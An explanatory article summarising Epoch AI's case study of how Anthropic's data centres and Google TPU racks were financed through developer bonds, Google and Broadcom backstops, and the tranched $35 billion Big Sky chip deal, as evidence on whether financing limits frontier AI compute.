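# Will financing limit frontier AI compute? Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic

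## The question, and the finance needed to follow it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train their models and run them for customers. The industry calls this computing capacity *compute* and measures it in chips, dollars spent or gigawatts of electric power (a gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor). Much of the progress in AI has come from using more compute. These companies, often called labs, now plan to spend tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on it, well beyond their profits, so they have to raise much of the money from outside.

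In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, published on 12 August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of American computing infrastructure while its annualised revenue was still below $9 billion. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt that outside investors committed to the chips and data centres involved, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Hutcheson reasons that if investors would lend on that scale against a young company's promise to pay, the leading labs should be able to finance larger projects as they grow.

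### Why the bill multiplies

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent $6.9 billion in 2025, close to the actual figure of $7.3 billion given in Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

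The two companies' totals are not quite comparable. Both sell their models partly through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026. Each company's growth rate is therefore safer to use than the gap between their totals.

Growth at this pace is hard to finance. When a bill quadruples every year, each year's bill is three times the sum of all earlier bills, so savings from earlier years cover very little. At the same growth rates, Anthropic's $40 billion would become $160 billion after one year and $640 billion after two, while OpenAI's $50 billion would become $150 billion and then $450 billion. These are extrapolations, not forecasts, but they suggest how soon the sums would outgrow familiar sources of money. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft,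 whose investment is already unprecedented in the technology industry, had combined capital expenditure of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*.

Some of the extra spending goes to higher prices rather than more compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* reports that lab compute is growing roughly threefold a year and that short-notice rental prices for chips have risen more than 40% from their low in February 2026. Supply is growing more slowly than lab compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A lab that triples its compute every year is therefore taking a rising share of the world's chips, and it has to outbid other users to get them.

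Financing is also difficult because nearly all of a data centre's up-front cost must be spent before any customer can use it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, including chips, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion. Even the lower figure is more than four times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time of its November 2025 announcement.

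### When a limit binds

A limit on compute is *binding* if loosening it would make compute grow faster while loosening the other limits would not. Suppose that over the next year a lab could buy enough chips for three gigawatts, raise enough money for two, and find enough buildings with a power connection for one. It will end up with one gigawatt. Financing for a third gigawatt would not change that, but connecting another gigawatt of buildings to power would double the lab's compute. According to a Stanford course page on AI infrastructure, usable compute grows only as fast as its weakest link.

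Hutcheson's claim is therefore a comparison between finance and other limits. Money can be expensive, even scarce, without being the binding limit, provided that something else runs out first. In practice the limits also affect one another, because a buyer with enough money can get around some of the others. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, about twice the short-notice price. A lab that could afford such a deal would have more compute immediately, but the world would have no more chips. Finance can therefore limit a single lab in a year when chips or power limit the whole industry.

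When finance is short, lenders usually still lend, but on worse terms or later. They may ask for a higher interest rate, in which case the machines still arrive but each dollar of revenue pays for fewer of them. They may lend less against the same equipment, say $70 for every $100 of machines, leaving the lab or its supplier to find the rest. Or the loan may close late. At fourfold annual growth, spending doubles every six months, so a lab whose deals all close six months late spends at half the rate it planned. The announcement of a large loan is therefore weak evidence that finance is sufficient unless we also know the interest rate, how much of the cost the loan covered, and how long it took to arrange.

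The Information, introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, described capital rather than compute as the primary bottleneck in the AI build-out. All three companies are *neoclouds*, young firms that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Because they depend on borrowing, their experience may not match that of a lab with fast-growing sales and rich suppliers.

Hutcheson's conclusion is also narrower than the headline question. Hutcheson writes that financing is unlikely to be the "immediate" limit, "at least in the near term", but dates neither phrase. The timeframe matters because the bill triples or quadruples each year. Lenders who comfortably meet this year's demand must lend several times as much next year, so success in early 2026 is much better evidence about 2027 than about 2030. The conclusion also depends on established companies that stand to gain from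 the deployment remaining willing to back part of the risk.

### Ways to pay for compute

The most obvious source of money for compute is revenue. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. People who follow the labs usually quote *run-rate revenue*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Based on that quarter's sales, Anthropic's was about $46 billion. OpenAI's tripled from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Run-rate revenue measures how fast a company is selling now, so lenders can't tell from it whether the sales will last.

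Revenue also arrives after the compute that earns it. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know what customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes Anthropic buying 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if it bought $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*. A lab may therefore choose to buy less compute than lenders would finance.

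A lab can also sell shares. Shareholders have no right to repayment, so this is the safest money for a company unsure of its future sales, but each new share leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the business. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total Anthropic has raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion on hand. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public for the first time. Labs can also issue *convertible notes*, which fall between shares and ordinary debt because they are loans that the investor can swap for shares.

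Most lab compute has come from cloud contracts. A *hyperscaler*, one of the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, buys the chips and the lab pays as it uses them. The lab needs no large sum at the start, but it often has to commit to future payments. Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its contract with SpaceX is easier to leave. Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips and can leave from early 2027 on 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Cloud contracts shift the need for finance to the cloud company, and Amazon, Google and Oracle now spend more on capital investment than their operations bring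 in.

The remaining route is the one Hutcheson studied. A company created for the purpose borrows money, buys the equipment and leases it to the lab for several years. The lab does not borrow, but it commits to the lease payments from which the lenders expect to be repaid. One attraction for Anthropic is independence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own need for compute first.

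### A loan for $100 of machines

A *special purpose vehicle* (SPV) is a company created for a single transaction. For example, an SPV might borrow $100, buy $100 of machines and lease them to a customer for five years. This SPV has almost no money of its own, so its lenders depend on the lease payments and on their *collateral*, the machines, which they can seize and sell if the payments stop.

The debt comes in two slices, or *tranches*. Senior lenders put in $80 at 6% interest, and the vehicle must repay them first. Junior lenders put in $20 and ask for 9%, because after a default they receive nothing until the senior lenders have been repaid in full. If government bonds pay 4%, the *spread*, or extra interest above that rate, is 2 percentage points on the senior debt and 5 on the junior. A lease payment of about $24 a year would cover the interest and repay both loans by the end of the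 fifth year.

Now suppose the customer goes bankrupt at the very start, while the vehicle still owes the full $100. The lenders' recovery depends on the price of second-hand machines and on whether a stronger company has promised to cover part of the loss, an arrangement called a *backstop*. The simplest backstop pays whatever the senior lenders are still owed after the sale. A *residual value guarantee* is a backstop that pays the gap between an agreed share of the debt and the sale price. Broadcom, a chip designer, gave such a guarantee for a loan in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. In the table, the agreed share is 70%.

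| Machines sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Junior lenders get from the sale | Full senior backstop pays | 70% residual value guarantee pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $80 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| $75 | $75 | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| $50 | $50 | $0 | $30 | $20 |
| $30 | $30 | $0 | $50 | $40 |

Under the full backstop, the senior lenders always get their $80 back, as long as the guarantor can pay. Under the residual value guarantee, they can lose up to $10. Under either arrangement, the junior lenders lose everything in three of the four cases.

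A default after two years of payments would leave less debt to recover, about $64, but the machines would be older and newer chips would be on sale. The lenders' safety depends on the debt shrinking faster than the machines' resale price.

A backstop can also attract more lenders. Rating agencies grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay, and a grade of BBB- or better counts as *investment grade*, which many insurers and funds require. A guarantee from a company with a long record and several lines of business can raise a loan to investment grade when the customer's own promise would not. If the guarantor also supplies the machines, the arrangement is called *vendor-supported financing*. Outside investors provide the cash, and the supplier provides the guarantee because it gains from the sale.

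This costs the supplier nothing unless the customer fails, and the supplier sells $100 of machines today. But after a failure, the rows of the table are not equally likely. If an AI lab stopped paying because demand for AI had fallen, other buyers would want fewer chips too. The machines would then probably sell for a price near the bottom of the table, while the supplier was also losing new orders.

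## November 2025 to early 2026: loans to build the data centres

On 12 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion programme to build data centres, starting with sites in Texas and New York that were due to come online throughout 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the plan as the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly, rather than through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google.

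Anthropic chose to work with Fluidstack, a British cloud company, rather than own the buildings itself. Fluidstack rents data centres from developers, who borrow the money to build them. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment. Most of the construction money therefore came from investors who bought the developers' bonds, while Anthropic promised to pay Fluidstack for years afterwards.

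### The five projects

Epoch AI identified five projects in which Fluidstack would rent the finished buildings for Anthropic's use. The table lists the *critical IT load* of each, the electric power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead.

| Project | Developer | Critical IT load | Debt | Date of the loan | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200bn | Priced 16 October 2025 | 7.75% |
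| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733bn | Issued 13 and 24 November 2025 | 7.125% |
| Abernathy, Texas | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.300bn | Completed by 29 December 2025 | 7.25% |
| Meridian Arc, Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.700bn | Priced April 2026 | 6.25% |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250bn | Closed 30 April 2026 | 6.192% |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.183bn | | |

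At these rates, the interest on all five loans comes to about $1 billion a year.

Investors agreed to the Lake Mariner loan almost four weeks before Anthropic's announcement, as TeraWulf (2025) reported at the time. Cipher had settled the interest rate on the Barber Lake loan by 6 November, also before Anthropic's announcement, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). It issued the first $1.4 billion of bonds the day after the announcement and another $333 million eleven days later, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Compute $1.733 billion notes offerings and data center expansion*. Investors had therefore accepted the terms of $4.6 billion of debt, 30% of the total, before Anthropic made its plan public. TeraWulf's bond announcement named Fluidstack and Google but not Anthropic, so the Lake Mariner loan is weaker evidence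 of lenders' trust in Anthropic.

The Abernathy loan followed in December (Paul, Weiss, *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering*, 2025). The two largest loans, for Meridian Arc and River Bend, came only in April 2026 and make up 59% of the total. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Meridian Arc HoldCo's US$5.7 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026) gives the terms of the Meridian Arc loan, and Hut 8 (2026) announced that the River Bend loan had closed.

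Across the five projects, developers borrowed about $10.6 billion per gigawatt to pay for buildings and electrical equipment, but not chips. The 2025 loans come to about $8.3 billion per gigawatt and the 2026 loans to $13.3 billion. At River Bend, debt covers 95% of the cost, according to Milbank (2026), which implies a total cost of about $14 billion per gigawatt. TeraWulf expects to spend $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt at Lake Mariner, but the two figures may not cover the same things, since the River Bend loan also pays for a substation and financial reserves.

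TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 came to this business from bitcoin mining, which also needs buildings full of computers and a lot of electricity. They already controlled sites with large power connections, which can take years to obtain. By working with several developers, Fluidstack and Anthropic could build at several of these sites at once. The move away from mining has been quick. In the third quarter of 2026 TeraWulf's bitcoin revenue was down 69% from a year earlier, and data centre leases brought in 83% of its revenue, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026). But these companies have a short record of building AI data centres, and their lenders had to take that into account.

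### How the Lake Mariner loan works

In August 2025 a TeraWulf subsidiary agreed to build data centres at Lake Mariner, a former industrial site in upstate New York, and lease them to Fluidstack for ten years. After the deal expanded to three buildings, rent over the ten years totalled $6.7 billion, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*. Fluidstack has two options to extend by five years. Fluidstack owes no rent on a building until TeraWulf completes it.

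Another TeraWulf subsidiary, WULF Compute, borrowed $3.2 billion for construction by selling bonds. WULF Compute is the special purpose vehicle in this deal, and its lenders have first claim on nearly all of its assets, as well as a claim on a Fluidstack bank account. In *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, Moody's lists further protections, including a reserve for debt payments, limits on new borrowing and a fixed order for spending incoming cash.

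TeraWulf promised to give WULF Compute whatever money it needs to finish the buildings on time. This *completion guarantee* is the lenders' main protection against cost overruns, but how well it protects them depends on TeraWulf's finances.

Google backstops the rent. Anthropic will fill the buildings with Google's AI chips, called TPUs, so Google gains if the project goes ahead. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, sets out the terms. If Fluidstack misses its rent or becomes insolvent, Google has 30 days to choose whether to pay the overdue rent and take over the lease, or to let the lease end and pay a termination fee, which goes towards the project's debt. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can also cover the missing rent for a time and postpone the choice.

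Google cannot always choose the cheaper option. It can pay the fee instead of taking over the lease only if Fluidstack defaults after the first six years of the lease, or if the installed equipment can use less than half of the building's agreed power. If Fluidstack defaulted in 2028, for example, Google would have to become the tenant of a building full of chips, but if the building were mostly empty, it could pay the fee and receive a share in the company that owns it. The first Fluidstack lease began in July 2026 and the bonds fall due in 2030, so the six-year condition cannot be met while these bonds are outstanding. However, once Google has taken over the lease, it has a right to end it early.

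Anthropic also faces a risk if Fluidstack fails, because Google could take over the lease and become Anthropic's landlord. Google is one of the cloud rivals Anthropic wanted to depend on less. It would have to offer Fluidstack's largest customers, which appear to include Anthropic, continued access at a commercially reasonable rent, but only for up to twelve months.

In return for the backstop, Google received *warrants*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The August agreements covered 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each. At TeraWulf's share price of $10.90 in early November 2026, those shares were worth about $447 million. With the third building, Google's warrants grew to cover about 14% of TeraWulf. Google had to pledge them to the lenders until its backstop took effect, which gave the lenders extra collateral during construction. But a serious failure at Lake Mariner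 would probably also make TeraWulf's share price fall sharply, so the warrants would be worth least when the lenders needed them.

Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported that orders for the bonds exceeded $10 billion, more than three times the amount on offer. Moody's and Fitch nevertheless rated them Ba2 and BB, two steps below investment grade, and WULF Compute had to pay 7.75% interest. Epoch AI attributes the rate partly to the risk of construction delays and to the conditions on Google's support. All of the Lake Mariner loan had that support, so there is no way to measure how much interest it saved.

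### Who bears the risk, and when

Google's backstop for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the work. If TeraWulf ran out of money first, the lenders would be left with an unfinished data centre, no rent and no claim on Google for that building. A long delay could be almost as bad. TeraWulf warned investors in October 2025 that tenants may cancel their leases if construction is significantly delayed.

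Interest on the Lake Mariner debt is about $21 million a month, starting from the day of the loan. Fluidstack's rent will average about $56 million a month once all three buildings are complete. Each month of delay for the whole site therefore postpones about $56 million of income while the interest continues.

After delivery, the risk shifts towards Fluidstack and Google. Fluidstack owes the rent whether or not Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Anthropic's failure caused Fluidstack to fail too, Google would have to honour its backstop. In the three 2025 deals, the maximum backstop equals the debt: $3.2 billion at Lake Mariner, $1.733 billion at Barber Lake and $1.3 billion at Abernathy. The Block's *Cipher Mining lands full-site Fluidstack lease, moves to raise $333 million* describes Google raising its guarantee at Barber Lake by exactly the amount of Cipher's additional bonds. Paul, Weiss'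 *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack* gives the amount for Abernathy.

Even if WULF Compute receives all the rent it is owed, it faces a refinancing risk. The $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner bonds fall due in 2030, years before the leases end, and the rent received by then will not cover the principal and interest. WULF Compute will have to borrow again to repay the rest, and the cost will depend on how lenders view AI data centres in 2030.

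The rating agencies paid close attention to the construction period. Fitch rated the Barber Lake bonds BB-, one step below Lake Mariner's, because of "elevated completion risk" from an aggressive timetable. According to a report carried by Tiger Brokers, Fitch director Anubhav Arora later told Bloomberg that investors were looking at the guarantor's name and overlooking that rent starts only when a project is complete. Oracle, though financially weaker than Google, had obtained a better Fitch rating for one project by promising to pay rent from a fixed date, whether or not the project was finished.

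*The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, finds the same pattern across the market, with data centre bonds falling below investment grade when a large cloud company's support is absent, capped or deferred until the rent begins. Lenders then bear the construction risk, and the rating depends on the project instead of the guarantor.

### The loans of April 2026

River Bend was the only one of the five loans known to have reached investment grade. S&P and Fitch rated it BBB-, the lowest such grade, according to TheEnergyMag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026). Google's backstop for River Bend covers Fluidstack's rent and certain other costs under a 15-year, $7 billion lease, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Jacobs, an established engineering company, is responsible for design and construction, with a guaranteed maximum price. The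 bonds run for 16.5 years, roughly until the end of the lease, and the rent is meant to repay them in full, without a large balance to refinance along the way.

This structure also protects River Bend's parent company, Hut 8, which does not have to repay the bonds if the project fails. TeraWulf, by contrast, had to promise its own money to finish Lake Mariner. River Bend's lenders also accepted a lower interest rate and a longer loan than Lake Mariner's lenders did.

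Clifford Chance offers a rough estimate of how much Fluidstack's place in the chain adds to borrowing costs. About six weeks apart, Hut 8 sold bonds for River Bend and for another data centre, Beacon Point in Texas. Beacon Point's tenant is a cloud company with an investment-grade rating, while River Bend's tenant has no rating but is guaranteed by Google. Investors accepted about 0.2 percentage points less interest at Beacon Point, which would save $6.5 million a year on a loan the size of River Bend's. The dates and construction terms also differed, which may explain some of the gap, but the comparison suggests that investors considered Google's guarantee nearly as good as a strong tenant.

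Meridian Arc's financing was less conservative. Its $5.7 billion bond was the largest below investment grade ever sold for a data centre project, according to Cahill (2026), and has to be repaid or refinanced after five years. New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project* reports that Fluidstack owns 49.9% of the parent company and that the rest belongs to a company related to Coatue, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, the tenant and both owners would suffer at the same time, so Google's support is especially important to these lenders.

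Interest rates on the five loans fell from 7.75% in October 2025 to between 6.19% and 6.25% in April 2026. Lenders may have become more comfortable with the arrangement, but general interest rates, credit ratings and loan terms also differed, so the fall cannot be attributed to any one cause.

### Construction and the bonds by late 2026

Most of the promised capacity is still under construction. TeraWulf (2025) told investors that it originally planned to deliver all three Fluidstack buildings at Lake Mariner in phases through 2026. It finished the first in early July 2026. At the end of September, the site had 102 MW in operation, 60 MW of which was for another tenant, Core42. That left Fluidstack with about 42 MW, or 11% of its planned capacity.

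The first building also brought $600 million of Google's backstop into effect, TeraWulf (2026) said on its second-quarter earnings call. The lenders had waited about eight months for any of that protection, and the remaining $2.6 billion still depended on the other two buildings. TeraWulf and Fluidstack have since amended some of the leases to add capacity, include changes Fluidstack requested and set a new delivery schedule for each hall. In November TeraWulf (2026) expected the second building to start paying rent before the end of the year and the third to begin delivery in early 2027. Costs remained within its earlier estimate. The last building is therefore behind the original schedule, though the requested changes may explain part of the delay.

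Cipher had expected its tenants to move into Barber Lake in the summer of 2026. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher extended the lease there to 20 years and recorded its first data centre lease revenue in the third quarter. TeraWulf sold its 50.1% share of Abernathy for about $530 million, payable in stages until April 2027. Hut 8 (2026) reports that construction at River Bend is on schedule, with the first hall due in the second quarter of 2027. The Meridian Arc loan was partly for buying the land.

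All five loans have fixed interest rates, so the fall in data centre bond prices in autumn 2026 did not raise their cost. The fall matters for new projects and for the balances developers will have to refinance in 2030 and 2031.

Anthropic has also begun to rent directly from a developer, without Fluidstack as an intermediary. In the summer of 2026 it signed a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 MW at a site in Kentucky, for about $19 billion in rent. TeraWulf still arranged a Google backstop for the construction loan, which it announced on 4 November.

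## June 2026: loans to buy the chips

The five data centre loans paid for buildings and electrical equipment. The chips cost far more, and a separate group of lenders financed them. On 9 June 2026 Broadcom (2026) announced a $35 billion financing for more than one gigawatt of computing equipment, which Anthropic would use at Fluidstack's sites from mid-2026. The main backers were two large investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone. Apollo (2026) called the deal the largest private financing ever executed. Its internal name was Big Sky, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, which summarises Financial Times reporting.

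The equipment consists of racks, which are cabinets filled with Google's TPUs and the networking that connects them. The debt is $34.5 billion in total, and at most that much per gigawatt. Adding the $10.6 billion per gigawatt that developers borrowed for the buildings brings the total to about $45 billion per gigawatt. That is between the $38 billion estimate for a typical one-gigawatt data centre and the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive suggested.

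### Who owns the racks

In June 2026 Anthropic was an unprofitable private company with no credit rating, as Semafor pointed out, so it would have struggled to borrow such a sum cheaply in its own name. Broadcom itself could in principle have bought the racks and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, describes large customers asking for such arrangements. But Broadcom held $19.6 billion in cash at the start of May and already owed $66.7 billion. On 8 June it arranged for Apollo to take over the agreements to buy the racks and lease them out.

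A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform (named after "XPU", Broadcom's term for custom AI chips) buys the racks with borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The loan lasts as long as the lease, which avoids the kind of refinancing risk seen at Lake Mariner. Refinancing would be riskier for chips because they lose value much faster than buildings.

Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest takes roughly $8 billion a year. That would have been nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion. By May 2026 annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, according to Epoch AI, and the same payment would have taken about 17% of it.

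### Three groups of lenders

The vehicle sold its debt in three tranches. A1 and A2 are senior debt and B is junior.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | How the debt was sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes | To banks |
| A2 | $24.0bn | 5.75% | Yes | To investors in asset-backed credit |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No | At 98 to 99 cents on the dollar |

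Wells Fargo coordinated the sale of A1, working with BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS. Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley found buyers for A2. Apollo also invested its own money, which it described as "investment grade capital". Apollo owns Athene, a retirement business, and Blackstone took part through its credit and insurance arm. Retirement and insurance businesses often need investment-grade debt.

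Anthropic had no credit rating, so the senior debt depended heavily on Broadcom's. The rating agencies graded Broadcom A3, A- and A-, each three steps above the lowest investment grade, according to Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom Credit* (2026).

Investors in B had no such protection. The Paypers reports that Anthropic also did not give investors in the deal an early look at the accounts it was preparing for its stock market listing. A buyer of B who paid 98 cents per dollar of debt would earn more than the stated 8.5%, probably about 9%.

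### Money in instalments

Lenders pay out the $34.5 billion as the racks arrive, in about 16 installments over a little more than a year. The installments average about $2.2 billion, and lenders are due to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

This protects both sides from delays. AI XPV Platform borrows only when it has racks to buy, whereas the Lake Mariner vehicle owes interest on its whole loan while most of the site is unfinished. If a late building delays its racks, the loan for those racks should start later too. A default in the early months would also put at risk only the money that lenders had already paid out.

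Lenders, however, have to keep cash ready without earning the full rate on it. Suppose an insurer commits $160 million to A2 and pays out $10 million at each release. While the releases continue, it will have lent about half of its commitment on average. If it keeps the other half in government debt paying 4%, it earns about 4.9% on the whole sum instead of 5.75%. Some prospective investors declined because of this delayed schedule, not because of Anthropic's credit. A bigger loan with a longer schedule would face the same objection.

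### If Anthropic stops paying

Sources describe Broadcom's promise differently. The Paypers says Broadcom guaranteed interest payments. The trade publication Capacity says it guaranteed the chips' residual value, covering any shortfall on the senior debt. Broadcom disclosed a backstop for the customer's lease obligations, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Interest on the senior debt would total only about $5 billion over five years, so a promise that could cost $29 billion must also cover the loan principal.

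After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the vehicle sell the racks. Taking over the lease would make sense if Broadcom could use the racks or find another customer for them. If the vehicle sells the racks, Broadcom covers whatever the senior lenders are still owed, up to its cap.

The table shows a simplified default in which the vehicle still owes the full $34.5 billion. It leaves out unpaid interest, legal costs and any money from shareholders in the vehicle.

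| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | $30bn | $0 | $0 | $2.5bn |
| $12bn | $12bn | $18bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
| $0 | $0 | $29bn | $1bn | $4.5bn |

If the racks sell for $32 billion, the junior lenders recover $2 billion and Broadcom owes nothing. Below $30 billion, which is only 13% less than the total debt, the junior lenders lose everything and Broadcom has to start paying. The senior lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom cannot pay. They therefore depend mainly on Broadcom, while the junior lenders depend on Anthropic and the price of used TPUs.

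The vehicle will probably never owe the full $34.5 billion at once, because Anthropic will be paying for the early racks before the last ones arrive. Bank of America analysts estimated in August that Broadcom's exposure would peak at about $26 billion in September 2027.

### What used TPUs would sell for

Bank of America also estimated how much of that $26 billion Broadcom might lose. Its analysts assumed that chip prices would fall 20% a year and that a default would cut them by another 25%. On those assumptions, Broadcom would lose about $2.9 billion at the peak, Wallstreetcn reports, so the racks would still sell for about $23 billion.

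The result depends heavily on the 25% figure. If a default cut prices by 60% instead, the same racks would sell for about $12 billion and Broadcom would lose almost $14 billion. Bank of America had also helped sell the A2 tranche, so its estimate is not fully independent.

There are good reasons to fear a larger fall. Many cloud companies and AI labs use Nvidia's chips, and most AI software runs on them. For most of the TPU's history, Google kept the chips in its own data centres and rented out time on them. As a result, far fewer companies have the software and engineers to run their own TPUs. Bank of America analysts noted that chips of this kind have no mature second-hand market. Broadcom warns its investors, in general terms, that it may be unable to resell some products because they are custom-made.

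The racks' resale value also depends on their location. Moving them would require another building with enough power and suitable cooling, so they would be worth most to a buyer who could run them where they are. Google is an obvious candidate. If Anthropic's failure also caused Fluidstack to fail, Google could become the tenant of the buildings that house the racks, under the backstops it gave the developers. It would then have the power, space and expertise to use them. That might limit how far the price fell, but a buyer with few rivals could also bargain hard, and Broadcom would have to cover the difference.

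The reason for the default would matter even more. A general fall in demand for AI would lower the price of the racks, but if Anthropic failed because its customers had moved to a competitor, that competitor would need more compute and might pay well for working racks.

The rating agency KBRA (2026) advises judging such loans by, among other things, how competitive the hardware remains, whether another customer could lease it and whether another operator could run it. TPUs do better on the first criterion than on the other two. Anthropic chose them for its most important work, but the vehicle has only one customer.

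If Anthropic repays the loan in equal yearly instalments, the senior debt will fall from $30 billion to about $13 billion after three years. On Bank of America's price assumptions, the racks, which cost $34.5 billion, would also sell for about $13 billion after a default at that point. Broadcom's risk of loss is therefore greatest in the first years of the lease, unless a new generation of chips makes these TPUs obsolete sooner than expected.

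### What the backstop is worth

Investors bought Big Sky debt both with and without a backstop, which allows a comparison that the data centre loans did not. B pays 8.5% and A2 pays 5.75%, a difference of 2.75 percentage points. On all $30 billion of senior debt, that would save about $0.8 billion a year. The annual saving would shrink as Anthropic pays down the debt, and with equal yearly instalments it would total about $2.6 billion over five years.

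Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper limit on the backstop's value to investors, because A2's lenders are also first in line to be repaid. They would therefore have accepted less than 8.5% even without Broadcom's backstop. If they had asked for 7.5%, for example, their place in line would account for 1 point of the difference and the backstop for the remaining 1.75, or about $0.5 billion a year.

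In this deal, however, being paid first offers limited protection. The junior tranche is only 13% of the debt, so it can absorb losses only up to that amount. Bank of America assumes prices would fall 25% on default, which would cause a loss well beyond that if it happened early in the lease. Most of the difference between A2 and B is therefore probably due to Broadcom.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. The discount on B adds roughly a quarter to three-quarters of a percentage point to its lenders' return, depending on the size of the discount and how quickly they are repaid. Including it raises Epoch AI's limit to between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion a year. Before the deal closed, Semafor reported expected rates of 4.75% to 5% for the debt with Broadcom's support and 8.75% to 9% for the rest, a difference of about 4 points. A2 investors eventually got a higher rate than Semafor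 had reported.

A2 also pays a higher interest rate than Broadcom's own debt. Bonds that Broadcom issued in January 2026, due in 2031, pay 4.3%, almost 1.5 percentage points less than A2. Interest rates in general may have changed between January and June, but A2's lenders also had reasons to ask for more. They had to wait to lend their money, and they can claim money from Broadcom only after a default and only up to a cap.

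A more serious problem is that Epoch AI's limit uses the price of a small amount of unsupported debt. The $4.5 billion in B came from the investors who were most willing to take a risk on Anthropic and its chips. Without Broadcom, the vehicle would have had to sell almost eight times as much unsupported debt. Many of A2's buyers could not have bought it, because their rules require investment-grade debt. The vehicle would have had to attract more reluctant lenders by offering everyone a higher rate. If that rate had reached 12%, the backstop would have been worth 6.25 points on the senior debt, or about $1.9 billion a year, more than twice Epoch AI's limit.

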